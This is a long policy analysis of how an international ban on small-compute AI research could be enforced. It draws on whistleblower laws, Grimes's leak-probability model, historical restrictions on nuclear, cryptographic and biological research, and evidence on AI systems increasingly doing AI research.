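The SEC bases a whistleblower's reward on the money it collects from the offender. A fraudulent company has money to pay a fine, but a group of friends doing banned research may own little except their chips. If a court confiscated a $500,000 cluster and gave the informant 30 percent of its value, the reward would be $150,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Governments would have to offer a fixed sum from public funds instead. They would also have to reward people who had taken part in the research, since every insider in a small covert team would have done so. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

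### What AI whistleblower laws cover

California, the European Union and the United States Congress have passed or considered protections for AI whistleblowers, aimed mainly at large companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who handle safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

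The act counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about 200 years to reach that threshold, so the act would not cover a small covert team. However, an older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. If a ban made the research illegal, that statute would protect employees who reported it, without any new AI legislation.

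Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations to regulators, Congress or their managers, and would bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to remove that protection. Someone fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, and the Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But the AI Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, as well as military and national security uses. A European researcher who reported a secret training experiment might therefore be reporting something the act allows.

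All of these measures are designed mainly to stop employers from punishing workers, and none of them pays informants. They would help most at an established company that hid banned research among permitted work. They would help less with two friends working at home, who have no employer to fear, or an engineer in a classified state programme, who may face prison for talking to foreigners. To protect such engineers, a treaty would have to require each government to legalise reports to international inspectors, even reports that contained state secrets.

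### How group size affects secrecy

Grimes, then a researcher at Oxford, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many silent participants. For a group of constant size,

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

L is the chance that the secret comes out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year. The model assumes that people leak independently, one leak is enough to expose the secret, and outsiders discover nothing for themselves.

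Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. For the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, he assumed that all 30,000 staff knew and that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time Edward Snowden revealed the programme, after about six years. This makes φ (ln 2)/6, or 0.116, and p about 4 in a million per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same rate, based on 6,700 people and 25 years. The FBI forensics scandal, with 500 people and six years, gave 245 in a million. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to three sizes of project.

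| People who know | Chance of exposure within ten years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure within ten years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |

Even at Grimes's highest estimate of how often insiders report, a five-person team would almost certainly keep its secret for a decade, and an enforcer facing fifty such teams could expect fewer than one report in that time. A single team would have an even chance of exposure within the decade only if each member had a 1.4 percent chance of reporting it each year, almost sixty times that estimate.

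The model became controversial within days of publication. As nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out, Grimes had put a changing group size into a formula meant for a constant one. Some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as participants died, as if a secret could become secret again. In Grimes's *Correction* (2016), the formula adds up the risk over time:

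L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt).

The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, did not change. Under the corrected formula, a project that disbands can still be exposed as long as its members are alive, though they may have finished the work by then.

The data are a bigger weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed the number of people in each. The surveillance programme might have involved hundreds of people, or even tens, rather than the agency's whole staff. If 300 people knew, the estimated leak rate would be a hundred times higher, and the chance of exposure within ten years would be 18 percent for a fifty-person project but still only 2 percent for a five-person one.

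Robbins also notes that the cases include no small groups and no secrets that were kept. Leaving out kept secrets makes leaks look more common than they are, while counting staff who didn't know the secret makes them look rarer. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his lowest rate still understates the risk of a leak. The model is therefore a poor guide to the exact odds, but it does show how strongly the risk depends on how many people know. Halving a small group roughly halves the chance of a leak.

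### Believers and newcomers

Small teams may be even less likely to be reported by insiders than the table indicates, because their members can choose one another. People who join out of conviction do not expect to feel guilty later, and a reward means little to someone who thinks the work will save the world. Such a team also has no clerks or managers who might report it out of resentment. The people most likely to report it are outside the team. Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs to American universities and airlines, worked alone and avoided identification for 17 years despite a reward that reached $1 million. After newspapers printed his manifesto in 1995, his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing and went to the FBI.

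A team that needs more than it already has takes larger risks. It might look for a specialist, rent chips from a cloud company or ask an investor for money, and each approach tells an outsider something. If a team approaches m people and each reports it with probability r, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)^m.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in four accepts an invitation to join a secret project, and that each person invited has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. A team would have to approach about twenty people to gain five members, and the chance of at least one report would be 64 percent. People who refuse an invitation make good informants because they have committed no crime, feel little loyalty to the team and can claim a reward without asking for immunity.

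A secret project also gains insiders as it grows. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extends Grimes's model to groups that gain members. At his highest leak rate, a team that grew steadily from 5 to 500 people over ten years would have a 45 percent chance of exposure, compared with 1.2 percent if it stayed at 5.

Insiders are much more likely to report a secret project to build a frontier model than one to improve a training method. Five people can buy sixteen chips and test ideas without outside help. To use a discovery on thousands of chips, they have to involve suppliers, technicians and backers, unless they publish it and let others build the model.

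### Biopreparat and Dimona

Much larger groups have kept weapons programmes secret for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, later put its staff at about 30,000. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Biopreparat's scale stayed hidden from the West for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989.

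If all 30,000 employees had known, the secret would have had an 18 percent chance of lasting that long at Grimes's lowest leak rate, and less than a one in a million chance at his highest. Many employees probably did not know, and if only a tenth did, the chances rise to 83 percent and about 1 in 2,500. Either way, Biopreparat's staff leaked far less often than the FBI case would predict. They worked in a police state that divided up its secrets and controlled foreign travel, which seems to have kept them very quiet.

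The work also continued for a time after Pasechnik's defection. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, inspectors visited some of the sites in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. This failed the standard that American officials set for missile treaties, which was to detect violations in time to respond. A secret AI project would need far less than 15 years to develop a method and spread it.

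Israel's nuclear weapons programme was no longer fully secret when an insider spoke, because the United States had discovered the reactor at Dimona in 1960 and later concluded that Israel had the bomb. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona for nine years, secretly photographed the underground plant that extracted plutonium. According to his account in the *Sunday Times* in October 1986, Dimona had about 2,700 employees, of whom only 150 could enter that plant. The plant had been running for roughly twenty years. The chance that a secret shared by 150 people would be exposed in that time is 1 percent at Grimes's lowest rate and 51 percent at his highest, so Vanunu's disclosure fits the higher rate much better than Biopreparat's silence does.

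Before it printed the story, the newspaper had the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby question Vanunu in detail, the kind of expert check that Curveball's claims needed. But the newspaper could not protect Vanunu from Israeli agents, who lured him to Rome and abducted him before publication. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel kept its weapons and still neither confirms nor denies having them.

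Both cases are known because someone talked, so they don't show how many programmes were never exposed. But they suggest that a determined state could keep a project of several hundred AI researchers secret for years. Pasechnik could defect because he was allowed to visit France. Enforcing a ban with travel limits like those China now applies to some AI specialists would keep banned methods from leaving a country, but it would also prevent potential informants from leaving.

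### Interviews and lie detectors

Inspectors could question insiders directly instead of waiting for one to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher proposes similar interviews with leading AI researchers and with officials likely to know about a secret project. To prevent misconduct by the interviewers, he suggests that the researcher's own country could oversee the conversation. But if that country ran the project, its presence would defeat the purpose of the interview, since few people would confess in front of their own government.

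In November 2002 the UN Security Council tried to help Iraqis speak freely to weapons inspectors by letting inspectors interview them without government observers and take them and their families abroad for interviews. Many scientists still insisted on having a witness or a tape recorder, and inspectors had interviewed nobody abroad when the war began four months later. The scientists who said Iraq no longer had banned weapons were right, but the US government already distrusted such denials and attributed them to fear, so interviews without independent evidence did little to change its mind.

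Interviews should work better as cover for people who want to talk. If inspectors interview all 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies every year, an informant can speak without standing out, whereas interviewing only suspects would make each of them a target for colleagues and security officers. Eleven teams could manage this by each conducting two interviews a day. Inspectors could also question colleagues separately about their daily work and compare the accounts, which might expose someone who falsely claims to work on medical imaging. The interviews would not cover people who have never worked at a leading company.

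Scher also wants governments to fund research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require polygraph tests, which record changes in breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. In 2003 the US National Research Council showed the weakness of such screening with an example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. If the test were strict enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If it were lenient enough that only about 40 innocent people failed, it would catch two spies. At the same rates, in a group of 5,000 AI staff that included 20 violators, the strict test would catch 16 violators and about 800 innocent people would fail, while the lenient test would catch four and about 20 innocent people would fail.

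The lenient test might still help investigators decide whom to look into, since about one in six people who failed it would be a violator. But it would also clear 16 of the 20 violators, and a security service that trusted the result might stop watching them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

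## What earlier restrictions on research achieved

Governments and scientists have restricted research in other fields since the 1940s. Scher and colleagues cite several of these restrictions as precedents for Articles VIII and IX of the draft treaty. Each one's relevance to small-compute research depends on how cheap and dispersed the work was, whether it left physical traces, whether the researchers agreed with the rule, and whether the rule was meant to stop the work or only its publication.

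### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing and producing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, unless a government commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule is still in force and applies to private citizens as well as officials. An American agency decides which information it covers, and Scher and colleagues cite that agency as a model for the treaty's Research Controls division.

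Most people who knew these secrets worked for the government or its contractors, which could vet and dismiss them. Nearly all seem to have kept quiet, but wartime secrecy had already failed to protect the most important secret before the Act passed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Investigators identified Fuchs only after American codebreakers read wartime Soviet messages.

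Outsiders could also work out a bomb design themselves. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory had a few young physicists try to design an atomic bomb without secret information, and they produced a credible design. They worked only on paper, and a country following their design would still have had to make the plutonium.

In 1979 the government tried to use the Act to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it using only unclassified sources, by his own account. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, because it takes large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys". He gave the example of French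 physicists who overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction in the late 1930s, a mistake nobody noticed for about a year. He barred the magazine from printing the technical parts.

The ban on publication lasted less than seven months. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government abandoned the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed it on 1 October, and the article appeared in November. The Supreme Court never had the chance to rule on whether the "born secret" rule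 violates freedom of speech.

The Progressive claimed that the government's attempt to suppress Morland's article had revealed far more technical information than the article did. The magazine had an interest in saying so, but the government had a similar worry. According to the 1979 press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, government lawyers told the court that some of their own secret filings were more sensitive than the article. To show that the article was dangerous, officials had to explain which parts were right. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty with the code of a banned AI method.

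Publication had little visible effect on the spread of hydrogen bombs. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that dozens of countries could make or acquire nuclear weapons but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The difficulty of obtaining uranium or plutonium, along with treaties and political pressure, held most countries back. Secrecy about designs was a secondary safeguard, and *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the history of that secrecy shows the limits of controlling information as a model for AI. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for limits on large clusters than for a ban on research. In addition, a country with a published bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas a better training method reduces the number of chips a violator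 needs.

### Laser enrichment

Research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium is a closer parallel, because it could shrink the plants that inspectors look for. In the exchange that Scholl began, one of his critics claimed that the IAEA had heavily curtailed research into cheaper nuclear weapons, and that governments could treat algorithmic research the same way. Another participant replied that, as far as he knew, such basic research is legal everywhere, and gave laser enrichment as an example.

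Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need. It absorbs slightly different wavelengths of light from the rest of the uranium, so a finely tuned laser can act on it alone, which makes it possible to separate.

American officials have watched isotope separation research since at least the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Commission would then explain what they had to keep secret. Until they had demonstrated a process, researchers could generally work and publish as they liked.

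The government has also classified a few private inventions. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) classified parts of a laser enrichment method that an Australian company had been developing since 1992. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act in over twenty years. FAS later called the case unique, then corrected this after officials recalled other cases, involving another laser enrichment method and some laser fusion work from the early 1970s.

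Work on SILEX continued after it was classified. In 1996 an American company had bought the rights to develop it, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in North Carolina that would use it. FAS's *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* notes that arms control groups had objected because of the risk that the method would spread. The plant was never completed, largely for commercial reasons. A Los Alamos paper, described in FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, also made some details of the process public.

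Government scientists in Iran and South Korea also experimented with laser enrichment in secret, and inspectors learned of the work only afterwards. Iran admitted its experiments in 2003 to inspectors who had come because of revelations about its centrifuges. New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches* (2011), by a former State Department official, says that Iran had got further than it first admitted. In South Korea, scientists at a government institute used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, which is close to weapons grade. South Korea reported this itself in 2004, after accepting broader IAEA rules on what states must declare.

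The claim that governments have suppressed this research is therefore too strong. The IAEA can't ban research. Under its broader rules, states must declare enrichment work, even if it uses no uranium, but they may continue it. Scholl's critic partly conceded that the authorities leave related research alone and step in when someone develops a method for direct use. Nobody is known to have found a way to enrich uranium in a basement, but the reason may be physics as much as policy.

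Waiting for a demonstration would work badly for AI. A laser researcher may spend years on basic work before testing a process on uranium, which governments already track. Someone with a new training method can demonstrate it within days on chips that nobody monitors.

### Cryptography from voluntary review to export controls

Cryptography research is the closest match to small-compute research in cost and in how widely the work is spread. It takes mathematicians and ordinary computers and leaves almost no physical trace. Scher and colleagues cite the American arms export rules as a precedent because the rules held back private use of encryption until 1996, but Vermeer describes the same history as a cautionary tale.

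Before the 1970s the American government had little competition in cryptography. Then academics independently invented public-key cryptography, a type of encryption that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was keeping secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that foreign messages would become harder to read if people abroad used it. The NSA tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research.

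In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its upcoming conference on cryptography might break arms export rules. The speakers went ahead, and Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, presented his students' papers himself to spare the students the legal risk. Newspapers portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher and colleagues list as another possible tool, allows a defence agency to have the Patent Office forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that one military board had requested over 41,000 of these orders in 40 years and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the Defense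 Department since 1945. But only people who applied for a patent could receive an order, so an AI researcher could avoid one by not applying.

The NSA had more success once it began to talk openly with academics. After discussions that began in 1979, a group of university representatives and officials proposed that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author could refuse. Vermeer attributes the early success of this system to a consensus that national security was a legitimate concern.

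In 1989 the system failed to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox. The NSA objected to the paper and Xerox agreed not to publish it, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. One reader was able to defeat the restriction even though Merkle and Xerox had both complied.

By then the main dispute was over exports. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies generally could not sell it abroad without a special licence. They sold weaker versions instead, many with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days by using other people's computers while they were idle. Versions for American customers often had 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2^88 times as long to search.

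People had already found ways around the controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case without charges. Officials allowed the export of a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. PGP's supporters printed the program in a book so that people overseas could scan it back into a computer.

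The government lifted most of the controls under commercial and legal pressure. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the American constitution. An appeals court agreed in another case in 2000, after most of the controls had been lifted. These rulings would probably also complicate any American law against publishing AI methods, although the Supreme Court has not decided whether source code is protected speech.

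Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide, though motivated users could still get it. Scher and colleagues can fairly count that delay as a success. A similar delay would matter less for AI, because few people would use a new training method anyway, and those few are the ones a ban has to stop. The controls also did lasting damage to computer security, because engineers built weak "export" modes into common standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting flaws in 2023.

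The American government mainly restricted exports of cryptography and tried to influence publication. It never banned the research, and people in other countries remained free to develop their own programs. Few cryptographers thought their work endangered humanity. An international ban on AI research might have wider support, but the research would be just as easy to hide as cryptographic work was.

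### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria. Few laboratories could yet do this work, and most depended on public grants. Berg later wrote that universities and companies everywhere had observed the moratorium.

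About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could resume under safety rules and that the most dangerous should wait. The moratorium had lasted seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The NIH relaxed these rules over the following years as the risks came to look smaller than scientists had feared.

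Some researchers broke the rules once they were competing to be first. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the violation months later from the journal *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's permission. His trials became public within months, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

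Cline had gone abroad for experiments he could not get approved at home, as an AI researcher might. He was an established scientist with grants to lose, but the rules did not deter him. Still, many biologists seem to have followed the rules, even though the first tests needed only bench equipment. They had helped write the rules and could expect to do nearly all the work they wanted within a few years.

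### Influenza experiments and the funding pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, and nobody is known to have broken it.

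Over the same months, an attempt to withhold the results failed. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference that September. The board withdrew its objection in March, after seeing revised papers, and both journals had published the full methods by the end of June. The researchers were willing to stop their experiments for a year to calm public fears, but they still wanted to publish their findings.

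The pause was easy to keep because the research requires specialised laboratories, live animals and a lot of money, and the people who could do it knew one another. None of these conditions applies to AI research that someone can do with sixteen chips in a spare room.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later exempted roughly half. It lasted until December 2017, when a new review process replaced it.

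The government could enforce the pause through funding because it knew what its grants paid for. Privately funded experiments remained legal, as did work abroad that used no American money. Companies pay for most frontier AI research, so withholding grants would affect universities much more than the leading developers.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 they allowed American-funded work on bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan to continue because they judged that it fell outside the definition of covered research. Some scientists disputed that judgement after lawsuits made the correspondence public. The adverbs in Article VIII would allow similar disputes.

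### He Jiankui's embryo experiments

CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that scientists had adapted for human cells by 2013, made it much cheaper to alter the DNA of an embryo. Prominent scientists soon called for a halt to its use in human reproduction, since a child's descendants would inherit the changes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He said he had wanted to make them resistant to HIV.

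He Jiankui's experiment became public when a journalist found it in a register of clinical trials. He then released videos about it days before he was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong. Vermeer reports that other researchers had known about it and had not stopped him. The work violated Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

He Jiankui needed only a small team and fairly cheap equipment for the editing itself. But he also had to recruit couples, work with a fertility clinic and wait for a pregnancy, so his plan involved many more people than an AI experiment would. The project still came to light only after the births, and it might have stayed secret much longer if he had not wanted recognition.

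No other scientist is known to have broken the rule against editing embryos for reproduction, even though many laboratories have the technique. However, few parents have a medical need for embryo editing, and a scientist who tried it would risk prison for far less profit than a better AI training method could bring.

### Agreement, cost and duration

The table compares the restrictions on the features that matter most for small-compute research.

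| Restriction | Cost and dispersal of the work | Physical traces | Researchers' attitude | Aim | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons data | Designs cheap, bomb material costly | Plants and materials | Mostly accepted by those with clearance | Stop disclosure | Since 1946, with serious leaks |
| *Progressive* injunction | Cheap | None | Opposed by the author and some physicists | Stop publication | Under 7 months |
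| Laser enrichment rules | Specialised laboratories | Lasers and uranium | Little open opposition | Keep key details secret | Since at least 1972, while research continued |
| Cryptography | Very cheap, worldwide | Almost none | Partly accepted, then opposed | Limit publication and exports | About 20 years, with many evasions |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Fairly cheap, few laboratories | Cultures and equipment | Accepted | Pause certain work | 7 months |
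| H5N1 pause | Costly, few laboratories | Animals and secure laboratories | Accepted | Pause the work | 1 year |
| US funding pause | Costly, few laboratories | Grants and secure laboratories | Disputed | Withhold money | 3 years |
| Embryo editing for reproduction | Fairly cheap, many laboratories | Patients and children | Mostly accepted | Stop clinical use | Since about 2015, one known violator |

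Researchers complied best in the biological cases, where leading scientists and funders accepted the rule. That supports the defenders' claim that persuasion can secure much of the compliance a ban needs. But the two pauses that scientists imposed on themselves were short and narrow, and they expected to resume their work. If AI methods improve threefold a year, stopping all progress for seven months would forgo only a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. A ban on algorithmic research might last decades and would end many careers.

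None of these cases shows what happens when researchers accept a lasting ban on work that is cheap and leaves almost no trace. Recombinant DNA comes closest, but its moratorium ended before anyone had much time to tire of it. Cryptography work was equally easy to hide, but researchers and companies came to oppose the rules, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rules' failure came from the nature of the work and how much from the opposition.

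AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* responds to Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who feared that a long ban on AI would need a global police state. It argues that such fears have not come true for other technologies. Embryo editing is a good example, since countries have largely kept it out of fertility clinics without mass surveillance. But demand for it is low, and it would still require a patient however much laboratory techniques improved, so the example is more reassuring about the early years of an AI ban than about the later ones.

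### Violations that nobody discovered

Any such comparison leaves out violations that stayed secret. He Jiankui and the San Francisco team worked in fields where scientists expect to publish, and Iran's laser experiments came to light during an investigation of something else. A group that never published and was not under investigation for anything else could have escaped notice.

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. If V groups secretly broke a rule and each had an independent probability d of discovery, then

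chance that no violation comes to light = (1 − d)^V.

If five laboratories had broken the H5N1 pause, each with a 10 percent chance of being discovered, there would still be a 59 percent chance of no violations on record. Five secret violations are unlikely in a field that small, because colleagues would notice an active laboratory, but they would be harder to rule out in cryptography or AI.

Successful deterrence also goes unrecorded, because scientists rarely report experiments they decided not to do. The Asilomar rules may have led hundreds of biologists to drop an idea, or only a few. Without knowing that number or the number of secret violations, nobody can calculate what share of would-be violators the rules stopped.

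The evidence that scientists complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium is incomplete. Berg's claim of universal compliance covered universities and companies, which he was in a position to know about. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference and joined the consensus while their government was building Biopreparat, an organization that would use genetic engineering to develop weapons.

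## What changes when AI systems do the research

Earlier restrictions on research worked through people. Funders could withhold grants, courts could send violators to prison, and colleagues could report them. AI systems need no grants and have no careers to lose, so a project that relies on them leaves an enforcer fewer people to deter or question. But the project needs chips to run those systems as well as its experiments.

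Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a halt takes effect, and argues that this would make verification harder in some ways and easier in others. Anyone can copy an AI system, and the copies are much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people closely. This advantage is smaller when the AI system works for a human user, because an inspector who reads its instructions is also reading what the user wrote.

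### What inspectors could still observe

| Source of evidence | Project staffed by people | Project staffed mostly by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and payroll records | Useful if it recruits many specialists | Few or no hires to record |
| Past publications | Identify people able to do the work | The owner may never have published |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any member might talk | Very few members |
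| Chips and electricity | Chips for experiments only | Chips for experiments and for running the AI systems |
| Training code on declared clusters | Can reveal a new method | Can reveal a new method |
| Requests to AI companies' models | Reveal little | Can reveal the research itself |

Scher points out that most AI research now requires both human experts and compute, but would require only compute once AI systems were good enough at it. A secret project could then have fewer members, and so fewer possible informants. In Grimes's model, a small team's risk of exposure falls roughly in proportion to its size. A watch list of specialists would also miss someone with money and chips but no background in AI.

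OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much compute AI assistance for researchers uses. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI services a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, $600 would pay for ten H100s running around the clock, and $7,000 for nearly 120. The true number of H100s is probably lower, because customer prices include a profit margin. At the median rate, AI assistance for 1,000 researchers would take about 10,000 H100s, which is roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably spot.

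A small project that uses AI systems to do research could stay hidden. An AI model with a trillion adjustable settings, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes if each setting is stored in half a byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven could hold the model with some room for working memory. The owner of sixteen undeclared H100s would have nine left for experiments. One copy of the model can serve several agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at once.

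The effect of the extra labour depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, a hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips multiplies research effort 35-fold at their higher elasticity of substitution, 2.58. At the manufacturing figure of 0.7, it multiplies effort only 3.7-fold, and at an elasticity near zero it adds nothing. At the strong end of Scher's forecast, a ban cuts research effort to 1 percent, and a hundredfold increase would replace all the labour lost. Automation could therefore cancel much of the benefit of deterring human researchers, unless progress is limited by experiments rather than labour.

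### How much of the research AI systems do now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic rates its own work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of that research and development was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

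Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risk. The index measures the share of work, not speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

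OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and calls its measurements preliminary.

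The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, mostly through AI assisting people.

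The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the company's newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

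Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up might give others a road map for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Treaty inspectors would need to see this kind of evidence and keep it secret.

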